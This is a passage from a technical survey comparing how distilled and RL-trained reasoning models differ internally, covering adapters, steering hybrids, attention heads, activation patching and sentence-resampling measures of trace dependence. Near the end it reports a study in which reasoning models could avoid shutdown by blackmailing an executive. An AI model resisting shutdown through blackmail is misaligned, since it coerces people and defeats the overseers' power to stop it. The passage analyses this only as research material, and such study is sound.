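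The restricted training runs are compatible with both views, because different parts of a transformer can learn to do the same job. If an internal signal marks the end of a calculation, either attention or MLP layers could learn to respond to it by adding a direction that promotes "Wait". When researchers freeze one, training can change the other. Success with only the output projection therefore doesn't show that ordinary distillation relies on it, and success with a rank-1 LoRA doesn't show that the actual change in a student is that small.

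Shao and Wu also didn't train the MLP layers with attention frozen, which would be the most important comparison for testing their hypothesis. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar comparison, in which an adapter on only the attention matrices learned less well than one on only the MLP matrices, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). The MLP-only adapter did about as well as one on all the matrices. The same ordering held for training on OpenThoughts3 reasoning traces and for reinforcement learning on mathematics. These experiments treated the attention matrices as a group, so they don't rule out a special role for the output projection, but they make it unlikely that attention is the best place to teach reasoning.

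Finding the computation that distillation affects doesn't necessarily identify the weights it changed. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes models whose adapters changed only attention matrices. When the researchers intervened on the output of each kind of layer, the unchanged MLP layers still accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect on predictions. Those experiments didn't involve reasoning models, but the same thing could happen in a student because a change in attention alters the input to later MLP layers. The MLP-swapped model avoids this confusion because it exchanges the weights themselves.

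Direct evidence about the students' attention heads is mixed. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that were in the circuit behind a student's reasoning but not in its base model's circuit. Setting five to ten of these heads to zero in the 1.5B student lowered its scores on all four benchmarks, including a fall from 26.6% to 16.6% on AIME 2025. But zeroing heads that were only in the base model's circuit lowered two of the scores more. In the 7B student, zeroing the student-only heads raised three of the four scores, including AIME 2024, which rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Either these heads are not very important in the larger student, or the method for finding them is unreliable there.

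For the 7B student, the best-supported answer is that long reasoning requires the MLP changes and that the attention changes are not enough to produce it. It is still unknown how much the attention changes contribute. Hu and colleagues suggest also building a sparse adapter for the difference in attention outputs. Using both adapters together could show whether a new attention head supplies the check that is missing from the graph for "Wait".

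## Judging whether the mechanisms are new or came from the base model

A base model may already be able to check an answer or try another approach, in which case training only has to teach it when to do so. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Venhoff, Arcuschin and three colleagues, tests this by trying to reproduce a reasoning model's performance in its base model. The researchers leave the base model's weights unchanged, steer it with one vector for each type of reasoning step, and measure how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closes. This is constructive model diffing, which tests an explanation of how two models differ by trying to reproduce the difference.

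The paper's conclusion changed between versions. In 2025 the researchers suggested that distillation mainly taught small models when to use mechanisms they already had. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they recover about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning but only 11% for distilled ones. They now conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, while reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use existing ones. However, the low figure for distilled models may reflect the method as much as what those models learned.

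### Sorting reasoning steps into types

To get a list of step types, the researchers recorded each reasoning model's activations on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a Top-K autoencoder on the averages, with at most three features active per sentence. Because it has only 5 to 50 features, the autoencoder works more like a clustering method, with each feature defining a category.

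OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a title and description for each category from 200 of its sentences. GPT-4.1-mini then scored how reliably it could recognise a category's sentences from the description, how well the sentences fitted, and how distinct the categories were. The scores improved little beyond 10 to 20 categories.

Some of the categories are sensible, such as "Arithmetic Computation" and "Stating Known Equations" in the smallest RL-trained model. But the same list includes "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which is a subject rather than a kind of reasoning, and it separates "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" from "Symbolic Derivation", though the two overlap heavily. In the first version, the directions the autoencoder learned for different categories were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1, so the researchers relied on GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether categories were distinct.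 They argue that other ways of sorting sentences would probably work too. That is fair, but if so, a successful hybrid doesn't show that these categories are the model's own units of reasoning.

### Steering where the two models disagree

For the 2026 version, each reasoning model generated up to 2,048 tokens for each of 9,794 training questions, about half of them from the MATH dataset. The base model then predicted each next token in these traces. Wherever its top prediction differed from the token in the trace, the researchers recorded a disagreement and labelled it with the category most active in the reasoning model at that point.

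They then trained a vector $V_c$ for each category $c$, together with a small network $\alpha$ that sets the strength of steering from the base model's activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\,V_c .$$

Training made the reasoning model's token more likely where the two models disagreed. Results varied between runs, so the researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models and kept the set that did best on 788 separate questions.

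During generation the base model writes the text and the reasoning model reads along. Where the two disagree, the reasoning model's active category selects the vector to add. The combination is a hybrid model, and the researchers score it by the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap.

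In one example, a hybrid built on Qwen2.5-32B looks for the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ when $|ax^2 + bx + c| \le 1$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. It first gets 1, then writes that this "seems to be an underestimation" and tries specific values. With $a = 8$, $b = -8$ and $c = 1$, it gets the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model fails the problem. The hybrid re-checks its answer without writing "Wait", and steering affects only about 12% of its tokens.

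### Results for distilled and RL-trained models

The four RL-trained models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project, which applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Their hybrids recovered 76.4% of the gap on average, while the hybrids for the four R1 students averaged only about 8.5%. The reported 11% average also includes QwQ-32B, which the researchers describe as trained with a mix of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its hybrid must have recovered roughly 20% to raise the average that much.

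The table shows how the researchers steered each hybrid on MATH-500. The last column gives the most frequent category and its share of the steered tokens.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Tokens steered (%) | Most frequent category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.0 | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 | Restating the question (23%) |
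| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | Problem restatement (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 23.4 | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| ORZ-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.9 | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| ORZ-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.9 | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| ORZ-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 12.2 | Performing calculations (37%) |
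| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | Arithmetic computation (27%) |

The hybrids for the students generally received more steering but recovered less. At 14B, problem restatement and "metacognitive markers" together account for 99% of the steered tokens. Neither category involves doing mathematics, so steering may have made this hybrid's output resemble its student's without helping much to solve the problem. That would lower the hybrid's score whether or not the base model had the mechanisms.

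The pairs also differ in ways unrelated to how the models were trained. A student and an ORZ model share a base only at 32B. At 1.5B, the student scores 93.4% on MATH-500 and the RL-trained ORZ-1.5B scores 58.6%, so the hybrids have gaps of very different sizes to close. If both base models scored 40% and both hybrids scored 45%, the same 5-point gain would recover 27% of ORZ-1.5B's gap and 9% of the student's.

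The student's 93.4% is surprisingly high. The first version gave 78.6% for the same model, and *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) gives 83.2%. Using 83.2% instead would raise the student's recovery in the example only from 9% to 12%, so this discrepancy can't explain much of the contrast.

The 32B comparison is the fairest because the two reasoning models have the same base and nearly equal final scores. The student's hybrid still does worse, and a difference in the gap between base and final scores can't explain that. This is the paper's best evidence that distillation and reinforcement learning change a model differently, though it compares only one student with one RL-trained model.

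### The same pairs gave different results in 2025

The first version of the paper tested the same four students with an earlier form of the method:

| Reasoning model | GSM8K: base → hybrid → reasoning (%) | Gap recovered (%) | MATH-500: base → hybrid → reasoning (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.8 → 80.8 → 80.8 | 0 | 66.2 → 68.4 → 78.6 | 18 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8 → 63.4 → 83.4 | 56 | 27.8 → 29.6 → 79.8 | 4 |
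| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8 → 93.0 → 94.2 | 65 | 59.1 → 74.6 → 85.7 | 58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6 → 94.4 → 94.8 | 82 | 59.4 → 74.6 → 86.0 | 57 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.6 → 94.8 → 96.4 | 58 | 63.4 → 84.4 → 86.4 | 91 |

The four students' hybrids recovered an average of 42% of the gap across the two benchmarks, compared with about 8.5% in 2026. QwQ-32B fell from an average of about 75% to roughly 20%. None of these models changed in between, so the share of the gap recovered depends heavily on how the researchers build the hybrid.

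The measure is also unreliable when the gap between the student and its base model is small. On GSM8K, the 1.5B student and the hybrid both scored 3 points below the base model. The formula gives 100%, but the researchers list the result as 0%. The 82% for the 32B student on GSM8K is a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2.

The earlier hybrid, unlike the later one, also used a general vector, trained on randomly chosen reasoning traces to capture what they had in common, such as writing in the first person. The researchers tested how much this vector contributed to the QwQ-32B hybrid on MATH-500.

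| Steering | Accuracy (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 63.4 | 0 |
| General vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2 | 60 |
| General vector plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8 | 63 |
| General vector plus category vectors chosen by QwQ-32B | 84.4 | 91 |

The full result needs the right vectors at the right time, as the researchers emphasise, but the general vector alone supplied 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the category correctly added 6.6. Most of this hybrid's improvement therefore came from a general push towards the style of a reasoning trace. This is evidence that the base model could already do much of the reasoning, but weaker evidence that what QwQ-32B learned was when to use each mechanism.

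### How much the reasoning model contributes

A hybrid might also do well because the reasoning model is feeding it the solution. The first version of the paper rules this out on the grounds that 15 vectors carry too little information to supply the right tokens for hundreds of problems. That argument overlooks how often the reasoning model gets to choose. If it steers 12% of tokens and picks one of 15 categories each time, its choices can carry up to

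$$H(0.12) + 0.12 \log_2 15 \approx 0.53 + 0.47 = 1.0$$

bits per token, where $H$ is the entropy of the decision whether to steer. Over 1,000 tokens that is about 1,000 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10. The earlier hybrid had a further channel, because it tried several steering strengths at each steered token and kept the result that the reasoning model found most probable.

Nothing suggests that the reasoning models pass on answers this way, and a hybrid may well use far less than this limit. But some of the hybrid's accuracy could come from the reasoning model's judgement about the current problem. A useful control would take the reasoning model's choices from a different problem of the same type. This would keep the usual order of steps but remove any help specific to the question.

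Steering also adds trained parameters. For a base model with 5,120 numbers per activation, the first layer of the 2026 strength network has about 2.6 million weights. The vectors and this network are trained on the reasoning model's own text, so they could add a new response to the base model as well as activate an existing one. High recovery is consistent with the base model already having the mechanism, but does not prove it.

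Prompting is another complication, because Hu, Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scores from 41.7% to 70.1% on MATH-500 depending on the prompt template. That range is wider than the best hybrid's 21-point gain. In the 2026 version, the base model receives only the question, while the reasoning models are also asked to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The researchers chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering. But part of the gap might then come from the base model not knowing to write out its steps and state a clear answer. "Answer declarations" make up 28% of the steered tokens for ORZ-0.5B on MATH-500. Comparing each hybrid with its base model under the best available prompt would remove this part of the gap.

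### Low recovery for the students

If the students' hybrids fail because the base models lack the mechanisms, no reasonable choice of vectors should work. The researchers grant that the problem may instead be how they fit the vectors, and two details of their method give reason to suspect this. They trained the vectors on only the first 2,048 tokens of each trace, which leaves out many of the later re-checks of a finished answer. Each hybrid also adds one fixed direction per category, scaled up or down. If "metacognitive self-prompts" covers both doubting a calculation and looking for another method, a single direction may not produce either behavior well.

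The rank-1 LoRA trained on R1 traces recovered most of the gap, which shows how much the form of the intervention matters. Unlike the category vectors, the LoRA acts in every layer and at every token. The low recovery for the students therefore doesn't mean that their reasoning requires a large change to the network.

A student's text is also further from what its base model would write. The hybrid steers where the two models disagree, so the share of steered tokens roughly measures this distance. At 32B, it is 23.4% for the student and 12.2% for ORZ-32B. As a crude check, if each important disagreement has the same chance of being resolved, and a solution with the RL-trained model's number of disagreements succeeds 76% of the time, doubling that number would lower the success rate to $0.76^2$, or 58%. This is still far above the students' average, so the number of disagreements probably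 doesn't fully explain the gap. The students' disagreements would also have to be harder to resolve, perhaps because the base model lacks a mechanism or because one vector covers too many different cases.

### How distilled and RL-trained models reason

Evidence from the text suggests that distillation and reinforcement learning have different effects. Hu, Lu and colleagues compared their own student, trained on 920 R1 traces, with three models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. One of the three is the ORZ-32B used in the hybrid experiments.

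| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average tokens on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 16.8 | 70.1 | 1,148 |
| Student | 61.2 | 93.8 | 13,975 |
| DAPO-32B | 50.6 | 68.0 | 7,916 |
| ORZ-32B | 41.9 | 90.7 | 10,174 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 27.3 | 89.2 | 1,182 |

DAPO-32B's low score on MATH-500 is probably an artefact of training that rewarded only whole-number answers. SimpleRL-32B gained 19 points on MATH-500 with responses about as short as the base model's. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a base model's performance greatly without making it reason at length, which fits the view that the base model already had the ability.

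The RL-trained models also kept the base model's writing style. They worked through numbered steps and almost never wrote "wait", "maybe" or "alternatively", while the student used these words about as often as R1 does. By GPT-4o's count, the student also tried a different approach and monitored its own reasoning much more often than the other models did, nearly eight times each per response on AIME 2024.

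GPT-4o may have been counting the words, so the researchers also banned the student from writing the most distinctive ones. Both counts fell by about 40% but stayed above those of the RL-trained models, and the student sometimes expressed the same doubts in Chinese. Its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. The student had therefore learned more than which words to use, but the words, or something else the ban disrupted, clearly helped it on hard problems.

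Hu, Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't increase these behaviours much in models of this size. The conclusion shouldn't be extended to reinforcement learning in general, since the much larger R1-Zero came to write "wait" without seeing any example traces.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro convert each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a sequence of moves between them, with each move labelled as calculating, verifying or backtracking. Human checkers judged about 80% of these conversions correct on MATH-500. By this measure, QwQ-32B explored and verified more than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But QwQ-32B had supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and the two models' training data differed. Fine-tuning could have taught QwQ-32B to verify, and reinforcement learning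 could then have strengthened that behaviour, which would fit the results of Hu, Lu and colleagues.

*ReJump* also compared two students with their teacher and their base models. Tree similarity measures how similarly two traces divide up a problem, ignoring the content of the steps. Move similarity compares how often one kind of move follows another. Both are 1 for a perfect match. In the Game of 24, the model must make 24 from four given numbers.

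| Student and task | Tree similarity to base | Tree similarity to R1 | Move similarity to base | Move similarity to R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| 14B, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| 32B, Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The students' moves resemble R1's more than their base models' on both tasks. On MATH-500, however, the way they divide up problems resembles R1's and their base models' about equally. Individual attempts at a solution became no more likely to succeed, and often less likely. The students improved on the Game of 24 by making more attempts and varying them more. This looks more like persistence with existing skills than new mathematical skills, though the habits of verifying and backtracking may be new.

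A model can sometimes pick up such habits from examples in its prompt, without further training. When Zeng and colleagues put up to three R1 traces in the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models' reasoning moves became steadily more like R1's, but their accuracy didn't consistently improve. Both models are much larger than most of the students and had already been trained to follow instructions, so a small base model might not respond the same way.

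Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also have some effects in common. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) represented reasoning traces as graphs and found that both create more local loops, where the reasoning returns to a kind of step it recently visited.

### Changes in the attention heads

Park and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of the model's internals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same mathematical dataset in two ways, by imitating reasoning traces and by reinforcement learning with GRPO, and checked every 100 steps which attention heads had joined the model's circuit. Imitation added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end of training. Reinforcement learning added few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. In DeepSeek's own distilled models, about two thirds of the base circuit's heads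 and all of its MLP layers remained active, so distillation seems to extend the base circuit without replacing it.

This matches the idea that distillation adds more new mechanisms than reinforcement learning does. But the method finds circuits by contrasting how responses open, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" for a base model. Heads that produce R1's conversational opening would count as new reasoning heads. Reinforcement learning leaves the base model's style mostly intact, so it would add few such heads even if it substantially changed the later reasoning. Contrasting mid-solution positions would be a better test.

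### An old signal with a new response

The low recovery for the students is mostly compatible with the success of the rank-1 LoRA and with the evidence that backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B uses a direction already present in its base model. These findings seem to conflict if we don't distinguish between the signal a model uses, its response to that signal, and the number of parameters involved.

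Suppose a base model's activation $x$ already has a component along a direction $a$ that is larger when the latest result looks doubtful, but the model doesn't use it. Training then adds a rank-1 change to one matrix, so that its output gains the term $b\,(a^{\top}x)$, where $b$ is a direction that raises the logit of "Wait". If the change adds 4 to that logit only where the result looks doubtful, a 1% probability of "Wait" rises to 36% there and stays at 1% elsewhere. Training has added a new response to a signal the base model already had. With 4,096 numbers per activation, $a$ and $b$ together have 8,192 parameters, about a millionth of an 8-billion-parameter model.

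This example would be consistent with the results of all the experiments. A vector computed from the base model's activations would make the student backtrack but leave the base model unaffected. A tiny adapter would be enough to teach the behaviour. A hybrid built on the base model could still recover little, because the base model lacks the response and the hybrid's vectors might reproduce it poorly. The hesitation circuit in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is similar, in that new features seem to respond to old representations.

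In this example, distillation installs a mechanism only if "mechanism" includes the link from doubt to re-checking. The number of parameters changed doesn't determine whether the mechanism is new, since a very small change can create a new link.

The number of parameters needed may still depend on the kind of training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reached 91% on GSM8K, within 5% of full fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. The rank-1 LoRA is consistent with this, because it has close to 10 million parameters. Imitating a teacher presumably requires a model to learn a lot about how the teacher writes, whereas reinforcement learning can work by adjusting what the model already does. However, GSM8K is easy for an instruction-tuned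 model, so 13 parameters may be far too few for harder problems.

In the hybrid experiments, every distilled model learned from R1's outputs and every purely RL-trained model learned from its own, so the effect of the training method can't be separated from the effect of the training text. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on traces written by ORZ-32B would separate them. If a hybrid recovered most of the gap between that student and its base model, the low recovery for the R1 students would be due to R1's way of reasoning rather than to distillation itself.

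## Testing whether the answer depends on the visible reasoning

A student's answer can depend on its trace even if the trace misdescribes how the student reached it. In the invented trace about 6 and 8, the student first gives 48 and then corrects it to 24. If the student had already computed 24 before writing anything, deleting the correction would not change its answer. But suppose the answer did depend on the correction, and the student made the correction only because of a hint it never mentioned. Then the answer would depend on the trace, even though the trace omits part of what produced it. Dependence is easier to test than truthfulness because a researcher can change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

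The R1 students' answers do depend on their traces, but most single sentences make little measurable difference.

### Suppressing the trace

The simplest change is to remove the trace. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reasoning to Answer* with the Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B students and with R1 itself. (They are a Microsoft group, not the Zhang group that trained the correctness probes.) They filled the reasoning section with a single sentence saying that the thinking was finished, then let the model write its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 10 points for the students and about 5 for R1. With greedy decoding, Llama-8B fell from 94.1% to 77.5%, Qwen-7B from 95.4% to 84.8% and Qwen-1.5B from 95.6% to 86.8%.

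These losses probably understate how much the students rely on visible reasoning. The prompt still told them to reason step by step, so they could work through the problem in the answer section instead. The 10-point drop comes from losing the long exploratory trace, and a student allowed to output only a final number would presumably lose more. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separately tests whether the answer section relies on the trace alone or adds reasoning of its own.

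Zhang and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any problem where a student ran past 10,000 tokens or broke the required format, with or without the trace. In the main runs, that left 355 of the 500 problems for Llama-8B. The excluded problems are probably harder than average, and it is unclear whether including them would widen or narrow the gap.

Writing a trace lets the student compute over thousands of extra tokens, which might help regardless of what the words are. Even a large loss would therefore not show that the answer depends on the trace's content.

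### Attention heads that follow the trace

Only attention can move information from the trace to the answer, so Zhang and colleagues measured where each head attends while a distilled model generates its answer. The heads that attend most to the trace, which they call reasoning-focus heads, are mainly in the middle layers (8 to 16 in Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in Qwen-1.5B).

In the plotted examples, the head attends first to the beginning of the trace and moves forward through it as the answer gets longer. It often stops near a "wait" or an "alternatively". If the trace solves the problem twice, the head may follow both solutions in parallel. The most likely explanation is that the answer section is a tidied copy of the trace's solution, and the head tracks which part is being copied. The hesitation word would then mark where the solution ends and the checking begins.

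This doesn't prove that the answer depends on those tokens. A large attention weight has no effect if the head reads nothing useful from that position, or if later layers don't use what it reads. In the same measurements, for example, all three students give noticeable attention to the start-of-text token, which contains no information about the problem.

A mistake by one student, Qwen-1.5B, shows the difficulty. It was asked to write $4(3r^3 + 5r - 6) - 6(2r^3 - r^2 + 4r)$ in the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The correct result is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the student wrote "C is 0". At that point, one reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the student confused the cancelled cubic term with the constant. That is plausible, but their fuller plot shows that the head also attended to the correct −24, so the attention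 pattern fits the right answer about as well as the wrong one.

### Patching the trace's conclusion

Activation patching, unlike attention weights, tests directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write 200 pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. Filtering for one-token answers and short enough responses left 59 pairs for Llama-8B, 67 for Qwen-7B and 22 for Qwen-1.5B. The researchers ended both traces in a pair with the same phrase to state the answer, and padded the texts to equal length so that the tokens lined up.

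They then copied activations from the pentagon run into the hexagon run, one layer and token at a time. If $d$ is the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6" in the final answer, the effect is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{hexagon}}}{d_{\text{pentagon}} - d_{\text{hexagon}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the pentagon run's preference. Patching the answer token in the trace's closing phrase raised the value to about 0.5 at best.

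The researchers describe this as flipping the answer, but 0.5 means that $d$ moved only halfway between its values in the two runs. If $d$ is +6 in the pentagon run and −6 in the hexagon run, halfway is 0, which leaves the two answers tied. The researchers don't report how often the answer flipped. Still, moving $d$ halfway is a large effect for one token, because the question and the rest of the trace still describe a hexagon.

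Patching the token in the trace works in the earlier layers and becomes less effective in the middle ones. At about the same depth, patching the last tokens before the final answer starts to work. The information therefore seems to move from the trace to the answer in roughly the layers that contain the reasoning-focus heads, which fits the attention results. The team patched the whole residual stream rather than single heads, so they haven't shown that these particular heads carry the information.

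In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) removed a related group of heads from the Qwen-14B student, those that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Removing 128 of them made no significant difference. Removing 512, over a quarter of all the model's heads, cut accuracy on 32 MATH problems from 64% to 28%. Removing 512 control heads from the same layers cut it to 37%, so these heads matter somewhat more than others in those layers.

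The patching experiment shows that the answer partly copies the trace's stated conclusion, since the patched token is that conclusion. It doesn't show that the conclusion depends on the reasoning before it.

### Resampling from one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues tested that earlier link by changing the text. They cut a trace just before a sentence, let the student continue from there 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. The comparison is clean because the student carries nothing forward except what it can recompute from the text, so two runs with the same text so far have the same probability of reaching each final answer.

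The student will often write much the same sentence again, which reveals little about what happens without it. The researchers therefore count only continuations whose next sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original $S_i$, judged by a cosine similarity below 0.8 between sentence embeddings. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

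where $A$ is the final answer with the sentence kept, $A'$ is the answer without it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

They applied this to 20 traces from Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten MATH problems, and repeated it on Llama-8B. They chose problems that Qwen-14B solves between 25% and 75% of the time, so that a single sentence could change the outcome. In both students, sentences that make a plan and sentences that express doubt or backtrack mattered most. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, though they make up more than half of all sentences.

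In one problem, the student must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over the next few sentences, the student's chance of getting the right answer falls. It rises sharply when the student writes that it could convert the number to decimal first. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so takes 19 bits.

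An older method, which interrupts the student after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, misses this turning point. When the student has just written that it will convert the number, it has not yet done the conversion, so the forced answer is no better than before. Across all the traces, this method makes calculations look most important, because their results can change the forced answer immediately, while plans take effect later.

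### A small example with counts

Suppose we want to test the sentence "Wait, 6 and 8 share a factor of 2, so something smaller might work" in the invented trace. When we keep it, 90 of 100 continuations end in the answer 24 and 10 end in 48. The next table sorts 100 continuations that start just before the sentence.

| What the student writes instead | Continuations | Answer 24 | Answer 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
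| The same idea straight away | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Something else, but the idea comes up later | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Something else, and the idea never comes up | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Comparing all 100 with the original gives a distribution of 70% and 30% against 90% and 10%:

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.15.$$

The counterfactual measure drops the 60 that repeat the idea. Of the remaining 40, 16 answer 24, so the distribution is 40% and 60%:

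$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75.$$

The filter makes the sentence look five times as important. It also leaves fewer continuations to count, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten remain. If an answer appears only in continuations without the sentence, the divergence is infinite, so anyone using the measure has to smooth the counts.

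### When a removed idea comes back

In 20 of these continuations, the student omits the idea at first but reaches it later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examine what happens when an idea never reappears. They measure a sentence's resilience by removing it, then removing the closest match in the new text, and counting the rounds until the idea stops reappearing. Their revised importance score, counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which nothing similar appears later. In the example, these are the 20 continuations in the last row, and the score rises to 1.76.

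They used this mainly on larger reasoning models, including a version of R1, in a scenario where the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. Planning sentences had more effect. All the sentence types had scored about equally on the ordinary counterfactual measure.

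The revised measure has a selection problem, though. A student that solves the 6 and 8 problem nearly always mentions the shared factor at some point, so the continuations that never mention it are mostly failures, regardless of what the original sentence contributed. The score of 1.76 measures how strongly mentioning the shared factor correlates with the right answer, and only part of that correlation is the effect of writing the sentence where the student wrote it.

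Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones, which many earlier tests of dependence inserted into traces. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but on MATH problems they ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Handwritten edits may thus be reasonable for testing mathematical traces, even if they understate dependence elsewhere.

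### Judging importance by reading

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a reader could pick out the important steps from the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this with traces from small Qwen3 models. It did not test human readers or traces from R1 students. The paper measures a step's importance by its advantage, the change in the probability of reaching the trace's final answer when the step is added. In the example above, the advantage of the "Wait" sentence is 90% minus 70%, or 0.20.

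They estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at every step and called a step consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of steps qualified with Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode off, and even fewer qualified with it on.

The language models then rated the steps. The table shows how well each rater's ranking identified the consequential steps, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and noise in the estimates limits even a perfect rater to about 0.6.

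| Rater | Steps rated | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model without special training (27 billion parameters) | All | 0.065 |
| Models trained on measured importance | From wrong responses | 0.28–0.30 |
| Models trained on measured importance | From correct responses | 0.065–0.10 |

Even the trained models found few of the steps that led to correct answers. They may have succeeded on wrong responses partly because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

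The paper opens with two similar steps from one geometry solution. One mentions a possible error in the problem setup, and the model's chance of success doesn't change. The other mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A and finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues call the two steps indistinguishable from the text, but the second says specifically where the error might be, and a careful human reader might well have predicted that it would help more.

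Even if the text isn't misleading, there is reason to expect low scores, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, and the trace doesn't contain those alternatives. A brilliant step that the model takes 99 times out of 100 has an advantage near zero, so a reader who correctly sees that it is important to the solution may still overestimate its advantage.

### Steps the student writes and ignores

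A step can also have no effect because the student doesn't use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked for such steps by slightly changing the numbers in a step $s$ to get a faulty version $s'$, then forcing an answer immediately. They did this with the earlier steps intact ($C$) and with the numbers in those steps changed as well ($C'$). If $y^*$ is the answer the full trace leads to, the step's True-Thinking Score is

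$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

Including $C'$ helps with redundant steps, such as a correct re-check. The re-check has no effect on the answer while the first calculation is intact, but it should restore the correct answer when that calculation is corrupted.

For Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. Most steps would therefore count as decoration, Zhao and colleagues' word for low-scoring steps, but some may still matter because the score relies on forced answers. This is also why it missed the turning point in the base-16 problem. Halfway through an AIME solution, the student may give $y^*$ almost no probability whichever version of the step it is given. The step then scores near zero even if all the later steps depend on it.

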